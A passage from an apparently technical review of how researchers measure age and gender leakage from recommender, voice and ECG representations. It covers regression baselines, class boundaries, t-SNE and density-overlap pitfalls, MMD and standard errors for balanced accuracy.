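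The predictions of such an attacker can even contain information about age. Suppose that ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, that the predictions are just as spread out, and that the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. The MAE is then 11.3 years, compared with 9.6 for always predicting the median age, and R² is −0.4. The predictions are too spread out for such a weak correlation. Moving each one 70% of the way towards the mean age lowers the MAE to 9.1 years, below the baseline.

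R² is therefore not the square of the correlation, as de Lange and colleagues point out. The correlation ignores the scale and average of the predictions, so it can show that they contain information about age even when R² is negative. R² can also be negative because training and test users differ in age. If the training users are ten years older on average, every prediction may be too high even though the attacker ranks people by age quite well. Errors in scale and average are easy to correct by fitting a straight line from predicted to true age, using labelled users from the test population who are not in the test set.

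An error close to the baseline may only mean that the regressor is too simple. Olijslager and colleagues found that their own voice vectors stored age mainly in a non-linear form. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) reports the same problem in vectors from medical images. After a linear method was used to remove age, linear classifiers could no longer tell whether patients were 60 or older (AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 across age and sex), but a neural network still could (AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 for age).

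### Two reference points for heart recordings

Chen and Seita (2026) give a good example of careful reporting in *TIBECG*. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a hospital ECG has twelve channels, called leads. Chen and Seita consider a device that sends a ten-second recording from one lead to a cloud service, where a classifier returns nine diagnostic scores. The service needs the waveform for the diagnosis but could also use it to estimate the patient's age and sex.

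TIBECG is a neural network that rewrites the waveform before it leaves the device. It compresses the 2,500 time points to a smaller number, L, and then expands them back to 2,500. Training only requires the diagnostic classifier to give the same scores as before and uses no age or sex labels, so any loss of information about age and sex is a side effect of the compression.

Chen and Seita tested this on 6,386 recordings, divided into ten parts. They trained new attackers for each combination of lead, part and waveform version, with separate ones for age and sex. They trained each attacker from three random starting points and kept the result with the most leakage, then took the median over the ten parts. They could not tell whether different recordings came from the same patient, so some people may be in both the training and the test data.

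For the unmodified waveform, they retrained any age attacker whose MAE on validation data was above 95% of the error from predicting the training mean, because such an attacker had learned almost nothing. The rule for sex was similar. Without this retraining, a failed attack on the original signal would have made it look as if there was little to protect. They did not apply these rules to the rewritten waveforms, where a failed attack would count as protection. Retraining a fixed number of times on those waveforms as well would have made the comparison fairer.

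Chen and Seita scored attackers that predict sex by AUC* = max(AUC, 1 − AUC), so an AUC of 0.30 counts as 0.70. They used the test data to choose whether to reverse an attacker's predictions, which slightly favours the attacker. With about 640 recordings per part and equal numbers of men and women, an attacker that guessed at random would average an AUC* of about 0.52.

Chen and Seita then placed each result between two reference points. The first is the attacker's error on the unmodified waveform, E_C, with a median over the twelve leads of 11.06 years. The second is its error when it sees only the nine diagnostic scores, E_O, with a median of 13.89 years. For a rewritten waveform with error E, the privacy gain is

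P_age = 100 × (E − E_C)/(E_O − E_C)

The gain is 0% if the attacker does as well as on the original signal, and 100% if it does only as well as with the scores. The formula for sex is the same with AUC* in place of the error and the signs reversed. For lead V4, with L = 500, the results were:

| | Original waveform | Rewritten waveform | Diagnostic scores only | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
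| Age, MAE in years | 10.756 | 11.419 | 13.904 | 21.07% |
| Sex, AUC* | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.683 | 7.55% |

The age error rose by 0.663 years out of a possible 3.148, which closes 21% of the gap. AUC* fell by 0.012 out of a possible 0.164, which closes less than 8%. Without the reference points, readers could not compare eight months of extra age error with a 0.012 drop in AUC*. The original units are still needed, because an 8% privacy gain might sound worthwhile even though the attacker still ranks a man and a woman correctly 83.5% of the time.

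Chen and Seita chose L for each lead based on the smaller of the two gains, so that good protection of age could not compensate for poor protection of sex. They considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the classifier's diagnostic performance. The chosen settings closed a median of 32% of the age gap and 35% of the sex gap. Chen and Seita acknowledge that these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the same test results used to choose the settings.

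The percentages also depend on the reference points. The age gap ranges from 2.18 to 3.57 years across leads, so one extra year of error closes 46% of the gap on one lead and 28% on another. The attacker that is given only the scores has just 28 parameters, while the waveform attacker has 27,409. A stronger model might predict age better from the scores, which would lower E_O and raise every reported gain without any change in the waveform.

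A gain of 100% would not mean that leakage had stopped, because the diagnostic scores also leak age. Chen and Seita also tried a linear attacker given only the average and spread of the rewritten waveform, and its MAE was about 15.7 years on both leads for which they report it. Such a simple model can hardly do much worse than a constant prediction, so a constant prediction probably has an MAE of at least about 15.7 years. With the scores alone, the MAE is 13.9 years.

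In one comparison, which only reduced the waveform's sampling rate, the gain for sex exceeded 100%. Chen and Seita attribute this to an attacker that did worse than the one with the scores, and do not count it as extra privacy.

### Training on squared error, scoring absolute error

Chen and Seita trained their age attackers to minimise squared error but scored them by MAE. De Lange and colleagues did the same with one of their two models. Minimising squared error trains an attacker to predict the mean age of users with a given vector, although predicting the median would give a lower MAE. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) discusses the choice of error measure for forecasts in general, and *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to score predicted means by absolute error, since a forecaster who had known about the scoring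 would have reported the median.

The mismatch is harmless if ages are spread symmetrically around the prediction, but many online services have mostly young users and a long tail of older ones. Suppose everyone is over 18 and the years above 18 follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12. The median age is 26.3 and the mean is 30. Predicting the median for everyone gives an MAE of 8.3 years, and predicting the mean gives 8.8.

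An attacker trained on squared error that learns nothing will predict about 30 for everyone and have an MAE of 8.8 years. If it learns a little and reaches 8.5, its error is still above the median baseline of 8.3, and a researcher using that baseline will miss the leakage. Conversely, an attacker trained on absolute error that learns nothing will have an MAE of 8.3 years, which looks like a 6% improvement if the researcher compares it with the mean baseline. It would even pass a check like Chen and Seita's 95% rule. Their own attackers would not pass this way, because they are trained on squared error and would predict the mean if they learned nothing.

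The simplest solution is to train the attacker on absolute error when the score is MAE. If the attacker is trained on squared error instead, reporting R² next to MAE shows whether it has reduced that error.

### A leak that no regression error can detect

In the earlier example population, a quarter of users are 20, half are 40 and a quarter are 60, and the vector reveals only whether a user is 40. With or without the vector, the best possible MAE is 10 years, the best RMSE is 14.1 years and the best R² is 0.

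A classifier that treats the three ages as classes does detect the leak. Without the vector, its balanced accuracy is 1/3. With the vector, it identifies all the 40-year-olds. If it predicts "20" for everyone else, it gets all the 20-year-olds right and all the 60-year-olds wrong, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

Something similar could happen in a real recommender. If parents of young children watch many children's films, user vectors might separate people in their thirties and forties from both younger and older users, but be little help in predicting whether someone is above or below the median age.

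A removal method that trains against a squared-error adversary may fully reach its goal and still produce a vector like the one in the example. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) proves that the best squared-error attacker does as badly as possible if and only if the mean of the attribute is the same for every vector. The distribution around that mean can still differ from vector to vector.

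*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a continuous attribute, normally distributed around 0. The representation reveals the attribute's square but not its sign, so a regressor can do no better than predict 0 for everyone, even though the representation determines how far each person is from the average.

Grari and colleagues propose a different measure, the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation. It is the highest possible correlation between any function of the representation and any function of the attribute. In the example with three ages, we can replace age with 1 for users who are 40 and 0 for everyone else. The vector predicts this variable perfectly, so the maximal correlation is 1. The measure is 0 only if the representation and the attribute are independent. In practice, two neural networks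 are trained to approximate the best functions. Training may not find them, so a low estimate, like a failed attack, does not rule out leakage.

A check that takes less computation is to train a second regressor to predict the distance between a user's age and the median. In the example, its error would fall from 10 years to 0. A classifier that predicts age groups also works, provided the groups separate the ages that the vector separates.

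### Averages can hide a group of minors

MAE averages over all users, so accurate predictions for a small group barely affect it. Suppose 2% of an app's users are 16, and the other 98% have a median age of 36 and are on average 10 years away from it. Predicting 36 for everyone gives an MAE of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 10.2 years. Now suppose the vectors identify every 16-year-old with certainty but reveal nothing else about age. The MAE falls by only 4%, to 9.8 years, even though anyone with the vectors could compile a complete list of the 16-year-olds.

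Calculating the MAE separately for each age group is only a partial solution. A constant prediction of 40 is perfect for 40-year-olds, so a low error in one group may only mean that the constant is close to that group's ages. Regressors also tend to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate that of old people, because uncertain predictions stay close to the mean. If age and the best prediction have a correlation of 0.5 and the mean age is 36, a 16-year-old gets a prediction of 31 on average. Predictions around 31 may still be low enough to distinguish many minors from older users, even though an error of 15 years makes minors seem safe. The better test is a classifier for "under 18 or not", scored by balanced accuracy and by the share of minors it finds at a low false-positive rate.

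Brain-age researchers often correct this pull towards the middle, and the correction can make an error meaningless. They fit a straight line, αy + β, to the predicted ages as a function of true age y, and then calculate

corrected prediction = ŷ + y − (αy + β)

The correction formula contains the true age, y. *A deep learning model for brain age prediction* gives the example of a model that predicts 70 for everyone. The fitted line is flat, with α = 0 and β = 70, so the corrected prediction is 70 + y − 70 = y, and the MAE is 0. De Lange and colleagues likewise found that corrected scores indicate high accuracy even for poor models. An attacker does not know the true age, so a leakage test has to use the uncorrected predictions.

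### Dividing age into classes

Most studies of attribute removal in recommenders avoid regression and divide age into classes. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all existing work either dealt with categorical attributes or turned continuous ones into categories. They used three age classes themselves, as did Li, Fang and colleagues in their study of recommenders trained on users' own devices. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) also divides users into three age groups, to compare how well recommenders serve them. The boundaries differ:

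| Study | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | under 25, 25–35, over 35 | under 28, 28–40, over 40 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | under 25, 25–31, over 31 | under 27, 27–38, over 38 |
| *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* | 18–24, 25–49, over 50 | not used |

MovieLens-1M stores only age ranges, with code 25 for 25–34 and code 35 for 35–44, so some of these boundaries cannot be the actual age limits of the classes. The class "25–31" presumably contains everyone with code 25. The class "25–35" contains the same people if code 35 is left out, and everyone aged 25–44 if it is included.

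The position and number of the boundaries affect the score even when the leakage is the same. Suppose ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the vector contains a single number that is jointly normal with age at a correlation of 0.5. The best possible attackers would then achieve:

| Measure | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 9.6 years | 8.3 years |
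| RMSE | 12.0 years | 10.4 years |
| R² | 0 | 0.25 |
| D² | 0 | 0.13 |
| Balanced accuracy, younger or older half | 50% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy, three equal classes | 33% | 49% |
| Balanced accuracy, oldest 5% or the rest | 50% | 72% |

The same vector gives an improvement of 1.3 years in MAE, which a reader might consider minor, and a balanced accuracy of 72%, which the reader might consider serious. The oldest 5% are easier to recognise than the older half because most of them are far from the average age, whereas many people in the older half are just above the boundary.

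Grouping ages into classes also discards the size of errors. Mistaking a 24-year-old for a 26-year-old counts as much as mistaking them for a 70-year-old if both wrong ages fall outside the correct class. Mistaking a 36-year-old for a 70-year-old may not count at all, since both ages could be in the same class.

More seriously, a score near chance on broad classes does not rule out leakage within them. Li, Fang and colleagues reduced the balanced accuracy for age on MovieLens-1M from 61.8% to 33.5% for one recommender, where chance is 33.3%. Their attacker could no longer sort users into the three classes, but the youngest class contains both children and 24-year-olds. If the users of the earlier app, 2% of whom are 16, were divided into three age classes of equal size, the minors would make up 6% of the youngest class. A vector that identified all of them and revealed nothing else would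 allow a balanced accuracy of only 35.3%.

Olijslager and colleagues merged ten-year age ranges into "young" (55.5% of speakers), "adult" (39.1%) and "senior" (5.4%), partly because human listeners often cannot distinguish speakers in their thirties from those in their forties. That is a good reason for a listening test, but a trained attacker may detect differences that people do not, and a leakage test cannot find those differences once the ranges are merged.

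Age classes can expose leaks like the one in the example with three ages, and they suit questions with a fixed boundary, such as whether someone is a minor. If exact ages are available, a study can report a regression error with its baseline and add classifiers for a few boundaries chosen in advance. If the data contain only age ranges, the study can keep all of them, as *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* does with the seven ranges of MovieLens-1M.

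## Plots and density overlap

Papers on attribute removal often include a figure with one dot per user, coloured by gender, before and after the removal. If two clusters merge into one mixed cloud, the removal appears to have worked, but the picture also depends on the method used to reduce the vectors to two dimensions from 16, or from 200 or more. The most common method is t-SNE.

### How t-SNE draws a map

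t-SNE places users on a plane so that those with similar vectors end up close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. Turn distances into neighbour probabilities. For users i and j with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the probability that i would pick j as a neighbour is p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over all users except i. The probability falls with distance along a bell curve of width σᵢ.
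2. Set the widths. The perplexity of a user's neighbour probabilities is 2 to the power of their entropy in bits, and it works as an effective number of neighbours. If 30 others are equally likely picks and everyone else has probability 0, the perplexity is 30. The researcher chooses one perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each user this value.
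3. Define similarities for pairs. For the vectors, pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)]/2N, where N is the number of users. For the positions y on the map, qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), scaled so that all pairs together sum to 1.
4. Move the dots, in many small steps, to reduce the loss Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is 0 if the two sets of similarities agree.

The loss penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing points that are not neighbours side by side. If a pair with p = 0.01 gets q = 0.001 on the map, its term adds 0.023 to the loss. If a pair with p = 0.001 gets q = 0.01, its term is slightly negative, and the only penalty is that the pair uses up similarity that other pairs need.

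The formula for q falls off more slowly with distance than a bell curve because a plane has too little room to preserve all the original distances. For example, 11 points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. The slower decline lets pairs that are moderately far apart in the original space lie much further apart on the map, which leaves gaps between clusters.

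None of the four steps uses gender. The researcher adds the colours afterwards.

### What the map does not preserve

The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, because rotating the map doesn't change the distances between dots and therefore doesn't change the loss. For this reason, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, recommend leaving out tick marks and axis labels.

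Sizes and distances on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) shows this on artificial data. Two clusters looked about equally large on the map although one was ten times as spread out as the other, because t-SNE fits σᵢ to the local density. In an example with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 roughly reproduced this difference, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried gave a good result. At a perplexity of 2, even 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed apparent clusters.

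Beyond these examples, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that choosing a better perplexity is not a sufficient remedy. Suppose we add the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of users. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the neighbour probabilities and the map stay the same. But if C is large, all users are now almost equally far apart, even those in the same cluster. A map with two perfectly separated clusters can therefore come from data in which the clusters are far apart or barely differ. Readers cannot infer how different men's and women's vectors are from the width of the gap between them on a map.

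Conversely, nearly identical data can give very different maps. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the changes. They also sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated. After they added a single point at the overall average, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the central point was the nearest neighbour of most others and pulled them all towards it. Adding 220 such points to vectors of 2,225 news articles halved a standard measure of how well the map separated the five topics.

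Recommenders may produce such points by accident. The encoder has little data on a user with a very short history and may give that user a vector close to the average. Enough of these users could make a map look mixed even when the vectors of active users differ by gender.

t-SNE can also hide small groups. Bergam and colleagues drew a map of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. It scattered the frauds among the ordinary records, while principal component analysis (PCA), which simply projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, kept most of them apart. They also prove that no t-SNE map of a large dataset can place a single outlier further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the remaining cloud, however extreme it was in the data. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, disagree in part. They rate t-SNE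 as suitable for finding outliers, because people in an earlier user study did best at this task with t-SNE and the related method UMAP. The two findings are compatible if t-SNE shows some outliers clearly and absorbs others. For leakage the absorbed ones matter more, because the users whose vectors give them away may be a few per cent of the total.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE, and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. They conclude that t-SNE is unsuitable for judging how well classes are separated. It can show how much classes mix, but it exaggerates the distance between them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misreadings were common.

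De Bodt and colleagues mapped 3,450 human genomes with several methods and warn that t-SNE may exaggerate the separation between groups. It may put a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster, although the child's genome lies between the two. Users with mixed tastes could likewise appear to belong firmly to one group.

A better algorithm could not remove all such errors. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat the data as a graph that records which points are neighbours. For most graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the number of points. They cite an older result that almost every graph needs at least one ordinary dimension per 15 points for distances to reproduce it exactly, which would be over 400 dimensions for the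 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M. Film viewers' tastes are far less random than most graphs, so real user vectors need fewer dimensions. But the number needed also grows with the number of points for most graphs in which each point has only a few neighbours.

### When neighbours mix but an attacker succeeds

Leakage can be substantial even if each user's neighbours are almost equally likely to be men or women. In the earlier example, the means for men and women differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 100 independent coordinates. The best attacker adds up the coordinates and reaches a balanced accuracy of 69%.

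The average squared distance between two users of the same gender is 200, because each coordinate contributes 2. It is 201 between a man and a woman, because each coordinate adds another 0.1². Random variation in these distances is about 25 times larger than this difference. With equal numbers of men and women and about 6,000 users, roughly 53% of a user's 30 nearest neighbours would have the same gender as the user. t-SNE works from these neighbours, so its map would show the two genders almost completely mixed. The attacker succeeds because it uses only the one direction that separates the groups, not the distances between users.

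### Density curves and the overlap coefficient

To put a number on overlap, one can look at a single quantity, such as one coordinate or an attacker's score, and estimate its density in each group. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on every user's value and averages them:

f̂(x) = (1/nh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of users in the group, K the standard bell curve and h its width, called the bandwidth. The estimated overlap coefficient (OVL) is the area under whichever curve is lower at each point, calculated on a fine grid.

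The bandwidth h can greatly change the estimated overlap. Smoothing with a bell curve has the same effect on the density as adding random noise to every user's value, so with many users it can only raise the overlap. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1.05 apart, the true overlap is 60%. With very many users, the estimate would be 64% at h = 0.5, 71% at h = 1 and 81% at h = 2. If h is tiny, each curve is a row of separate spikes over individual users, and the estimated overlap is close to 0.

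A common rule sets the bandwidth h to 1.06 times the group's standard deviation, divided by the fifth root of n. Smaller groups therefore get wider bandwidths, which can make identical distributions look different. With 50 women and 5,000 men from the same normal distribution, the women's curve is about 9% wider than the men's, which lowers the estimated overlap by 4 percentage points. Using the same bandwidth for both groups avoids this.

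Chance also lowers the estimated overlap, because the curves of two finite samples never coincide exactly. If 273 women, the number in MovieLens-100K, and 273 men came from the same distribution, a histogram with 20 equally likely bins would give an overlap of about 85% on average instead of 100%. With 1,709 people in each group, the number of women in MovieLens-1M, it would be about 94%. Repeating the estimate with randomly shuffled gender labels shows what overlap to expect without leakage.

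Unequal group sizes can also distort the measured overlap. Each curve must have an area of 1, but some plotting software scales the curves so that their combined area is 1. For MovieLens-1M, this gives the women's curve an area of only 0.28, so the shared area cannot exceed 0.28 even if the two distributions are identical.

Some figures add density curves along the edges of a t-SNE map, one for each axis. The axes are arbitrary, so the overlap of these curves is too. For example, two round clusters three standard deviations apart overlap by 13% along an axis that runs through both centres. Rotating the map keeps the clusters the same distance apart, but a rotation of 45 degrees gives an overlap of 29% on each axis, and a rotation of 90 degrees gives an overlap of 100% on the original axis.

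### Four kinds of figure

Figures that look alike can show quite different things, depending on what determines the positions and the colours:

| Figure | Position | Colour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Map of the vectors | Recorded gender | Li and colleagues, first panel of their t-SNE figure |
| Predicted labels | Map of the vectors | Attacker's answer | Li and colleagues, other panels |
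| Attacker's output | Numbers the attacker computes | Recorded gender | Ganhör and colleagues |
| Single coordinates | Value of one coordinate | Recorded gender | Li and colleagues, histograms |

**True labels.** Clear separation by recorded gender on an ordinary t-SNE map is good evidence of leakage. The method places points without using the gender labels, so if the vectors contained no information about gender, the colours would be scattered at random. If the pattern is ambiguous, one can shuffle the genders many times and see whether the real colouring stands out. If a person has several vectors, they must all get the same colour in each shuffle, because one person's vectors tend to clump together anyway.

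The argument fails if the labels influenced the layout. De Bodt and colleagues describe supervised methods, which use class labels to find a layout that separates the classes. These methods can separate classes even when the vectors contain no information about them. For example, if 150 users have random vectors of 200 numbers and we assign their genders by tossing a coin, there is almost always a direction along which every man has the value 0 and every woman the value 1. Trying many perplexities and keeping the map with the best separation is a milder form of the same problem.

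A mixed map is weak evidence that there is no leakage. The groups may look mixed because reducing the data to two dimensions loses information, because they differ in many small ways that neighbours do not reveal, or because of the order in which the dots are drawn. If the software draws the men last, their dots can cover a small cluster of women. De Bodt and colleagues suggest drawing larger groups first or using a random order.

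Colouring a plot by an attacker's predicted labels shows how the attacker divides the vectors, whether or not it is right. A linear attacker trained on two-dimensional noise still draws a line through it and labels one side "woman" and the other "man", so the plot shows two neatly separated groups even though the attacker is right only half the time. Such a plot is informative only next to one coloured by the true labels.

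Li and colleagues map user vectors from MovieLens-1M, coloured either by users' true gender or by the gender a classifier predicted. After U2U-R, one of their two removal methods, the map coloured by the neural network's predictions had a single colour, which they read as a sign that the method had significantly changed the distribution of the vectors. But when they coloured the same vectors by the boosted trees' predictions, the map looked almost the same as the one with true labels. The single colour therefore came from the neural network and is not evidence that men's and women's vectors had become alike.

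The opening figure of Ganhör and colleagues compares MultVAE with their adversarial version, Adv-MultVAE, on the music data. According to the caption, it plots the output of an attacker network that infers gender from the users' vectors. Ganhör and colleagues write that male and female users in MultVAE "form fairly separated clusters", but the attacker was trained to give men and women different outputs. The distances in the figure therefore describe the attacker's last layer. Doubling all its outputs would double the gap between the groups without changing any prediction.

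Separation in such a figure is evidence of leakage only if the plotted users were outside the attacker's training data, and the caption does not specify which users are plotted. If they were new to the attacker, the figure could add little to the balanced accuracy of 71.7% that Ganhör and colleagues report for MultVAE. At that score, about 28% of each gender, on average, would be on the wrong side of the attacker's boundary. The genders are more mixed in the plot for Adv-MultVAE, but that result is subject to the same doubt as any failed attack.

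Li and colleagues drew histograms of each of the 16 coordinates for men and for women, before and after removing gender information. They randomly left out men until the groups were the same size, which makes the bars comparable but discards 60% of the men in MovieLens-1M. Scaling each histogram to an area of 1 would have made them comparable without losing data. They conclude from the histograms that D2D-R, their other method, increased the overlap between the genders while keeping the shape of the distributions. They judge this by eye and give no overlap coefficients.

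U2U-R left two narrow spikes at nearly the same place. The boosted trees could still tell men from women, though a reader might take the plot for the best possible result. The plot's scale can hide the difference between the spikes, because if the horizontal axis is wide enough for the original vectors, both spikes may fit into a single bar and appear to overlap by 100%.

Even with a suitable scale, plots of single coordinates would show only part of the leakage. The earlier calculation suggests that, at the end point of U2U-R, the men's spike is 2.5 times as wide as the women's and has the same centre. If so, and if the values are normally distributed, the two groups overlap by 58% on each coordinate. On all 16 independent coordinates together, they overlap by only about 1%, because a user who is moderately far from the centre on many coordinates is almost certainly a man.

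### Maximum mean discrepancy

Histograms and density curves are impractical for estimating the overlap of whole vectors. Dividing each of 16 coordinates into two bins gives 65,536 cells, more than ten for every user in MovieLens-1M. Two-sample tests avoid this problem by testing whether two sets of vectors could have come from the same distribution, without estimating either density.

One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the quantity that D2D-R tries to reduce. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width s determines what counts as distant. If w and w′ are the vectors of two random women, and m and m′ those of two random men, then

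MMD² = E[k(w, w′)] + E[k(m, m′)] − 2E[k(w, m)]

where E stands for the average. To estimate it, one computes the kernel for every pair of users, leaving out pairs of a user with themselves, and averages within and between the groups. If women are as similar to men as members of each group are to each other, the terms cancel. For the Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. A simpler kernel, the product a·b, gives only the squared distance between the two average vectors, so it would miss groups that differ in spread alone.

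The size of MMD is hard to interpret because it depends on s. If each user is represented by one number, and the numbers in the two groups are normally distributed with means 1.05 standard deviations apart, the best balanced accuracy is 70%. MMD² is 0.034 if s = 0.1, 0.19 if s = 1 and 0.011 if s = 10. Dividing every number by 100 while keeping s = 1 lowers MMD² from 0.19 to 0.0001, although the best balanced accuracy stays at 70%. It is therefore better to set s from the data, for example to the median distance between two users, and to recompute it after any removal.

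MMD nevertheless gives a lower limit on leakage. The distributions differ only in the parts that do not overlap, and each of these parts contains a share TV of its group. MMD is therefore TV times the discrepancy between the two parts. With a kernel between 0 and 1, that discrepancy is at most √2, hence

TV ≥ MMD/√2 and best BAcc ≥ ½ + MMD/(2√2)

For the example with s = 1, this gives a balanced accuracy of at least 66%, not far below the true 70%. The lower bound is much looser for the 100 small differences. With s = 14, the typical distance between two users, MMD² is 0.003 and the lower bound is 52%, while the best attacker reaches 69%.

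But MMD is very good at detecting that some difference exists. The test is to shuffle the gender labels many times, recompute MMD² each time and compare the results with the real value. In the example with 100 coordinates and as many men and women as in MovieLens-1M, the shuffled values would typically be about a hundredth of the real one. The test would show clearly that the vectors leak gender, even though a t-SNE map of them would look mixed.

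A low MMD is weak evidence that a removal method worked if the method was trained to reduce MMD, as D2D-R was. The method may have removed the differences that the MMD kernel emphasises and left others, much as a new attacker can recover an attribute that the training adversary could not. A separate check needs kernels of other widths or a different kind of test, preferably on users who were not part of the removal.

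### The classifier two-sample test

Another way to compare two sets of vectors is to train a classifier to tell them apart. This is the same as the recovery test, with the classifier as the attacker. A researcher who wanted a reliable measure of overlap in the full space, rather than in a plot, would therefore also use balanced accuracy.

MMD needs no training and uses all users at once, which helps when there are few of them. The classifier must set some users aside, but it can learn which directions matter instead of weighting them all by a fixed kernel. In the example with 100 coordinates, a linear classifier with enough training data would approach the full 69%. Readers can also interpret the classifier's score directly.

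The classifier should receive the original vectors, not their positions on a t-SNE map. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any further computation on two-dimensional maps, because the maps' distortions carry over into the results. In a leakage test, using map positions would usually make the attacker weaker. t-SNE also provides no formula for placing a new user on an existing map, so the training and test users would have to be mapped together.

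### What plots are good for

Plots are most useful for finding things that nobody thought to test. De Bodt and colleagues report finding unexpected clusters of retracted papers in maps of scientific abstracts. A map of users could likewise show that one group of women forms a separate cluster while the rest mix with the men, which a single balanced accuracy would not show.

A cluster found this way still needs a separate check, since t-SNE can show clusters that do not exist in the original vectors. The researcher could use half of the users to describe the group by its original vectors, then check whether the users who fit that description in the other half are mostly women.

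Unlike an attacker's score, plots also reveal collapse. Li and colleagues use the narrow spikes in their histograms to explain why U2U-R made recommendations worse. For one recommender on MovieLens-1M, the quality of the top ten fell from 0.505 to 0.443 after U2U-R but only to 0.503 after D2D-R, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. To make collapse visible, the horizontal axis should have the same range before and after removal. A second plot with a rescaled axis shows whether the groups still differ within the spikes.

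Finally, plots help find errors in the data. De Bodt and colleagues mention that maps have exposed wrong labels, duplicate records and differences between batches of data. They also describe oddly elongated shapes that can appear when someone accidentally includes the row number as a feature. In a leakage study, a duplicate that falls into both the training and the test set would inflate the attacker's score.

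Colouring the same map by other information can suggest what an attacker is using. In MovieLens-1M, men rated 174 films on average and women 144. If a map coloured by the number of ratings shows the same pattern as one coloured by gender, part of the leakage may come from how many films people rate rather than which ones. Training an attacker only on the number of ratings would measure how well that number predicts gender.

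## Sampling error and the claim that no leakage remains

A removal method counts as successful when an attacker's score falls close to chance, so the verdict can depend on a difference of two or three points. The random selection of test users often produces a difference of that size.

### The standard error of balanced accuracy

Suppose an attacker is right for a share a₁ of the n₁ women in the test set and a share a₀ of the n₀ men. If the test users are a random sample, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

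SE = ½ √[a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀]

One fifth of the users in MovieLens-1M is about 342 women and 866 men. For an attacker that is right half the time in both groups, the standard error of balanced accuracy is 1.6 points, so a 95% interval is ±3.1 points (1.96 standard errors). One fifth of MovieLens-100K, with about 55 women and 134 men, gives ±7.8 points.

Women, the smaller group, contribute most of the sampling error. Doubling the number of men in the MovieLens-1M test set would narrow the interval only to ±2.9 points, while doubling the number of women would narrow it to ±2.5. *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018) gives a formula for the effective sample size, 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), which is 981 for these 1,208 users. An interval of ±1 point at chance would require an effective sample of about 9,600, more than the total number of users in MovieLens-1M.

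The formula fails when an attacker is always right or always wrong about a group. If a test set has five women and the attacker recognises all of them, a₁(1 − a₁) is 0, so the formula gives no sampling error for women despite the small sample. Brodersen, Ong and colleagues (2010), in *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution*, propose reporting a probability distribution for the balanced accuracy instead. Their method starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates this for each class with the observed counts, and combines the classes. In the example, the success rate for women then has a 95% interval from 54% to nearly 100%. Unequal classes cause problems for other methods too. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) lists 23 cases in which intervals for balanced accuracy performed poorly, and 18 of them came from imbalanced datasets.

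For age, the simplest approach is to subtract the attacker's error for each test user from the constant prediction's error for the same user. The average of these differences is the improvement in MAE, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 years over 1,208 users, the interval is ±0.3 years.

### Test users, attacker training and retraining

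The standard error above treats the attacker and the vectors as fixed. But an attacker trained on other labelled users, or from another random starting point, would score differently. Retraining the recommender would also change the vectors and therefore the leakage.

A paper claiming that a method removes gender has to account for variation between training runs, because readers will apply the method to their own models. A company can ignore this variation if it only wants to share one particular table of vectors. Öztürk and colleagues trained four settings of their method with three random seeds each, and the leakage varied by at most 0.8 points. It varied far more between the runs of AdvX in the LEGO study.

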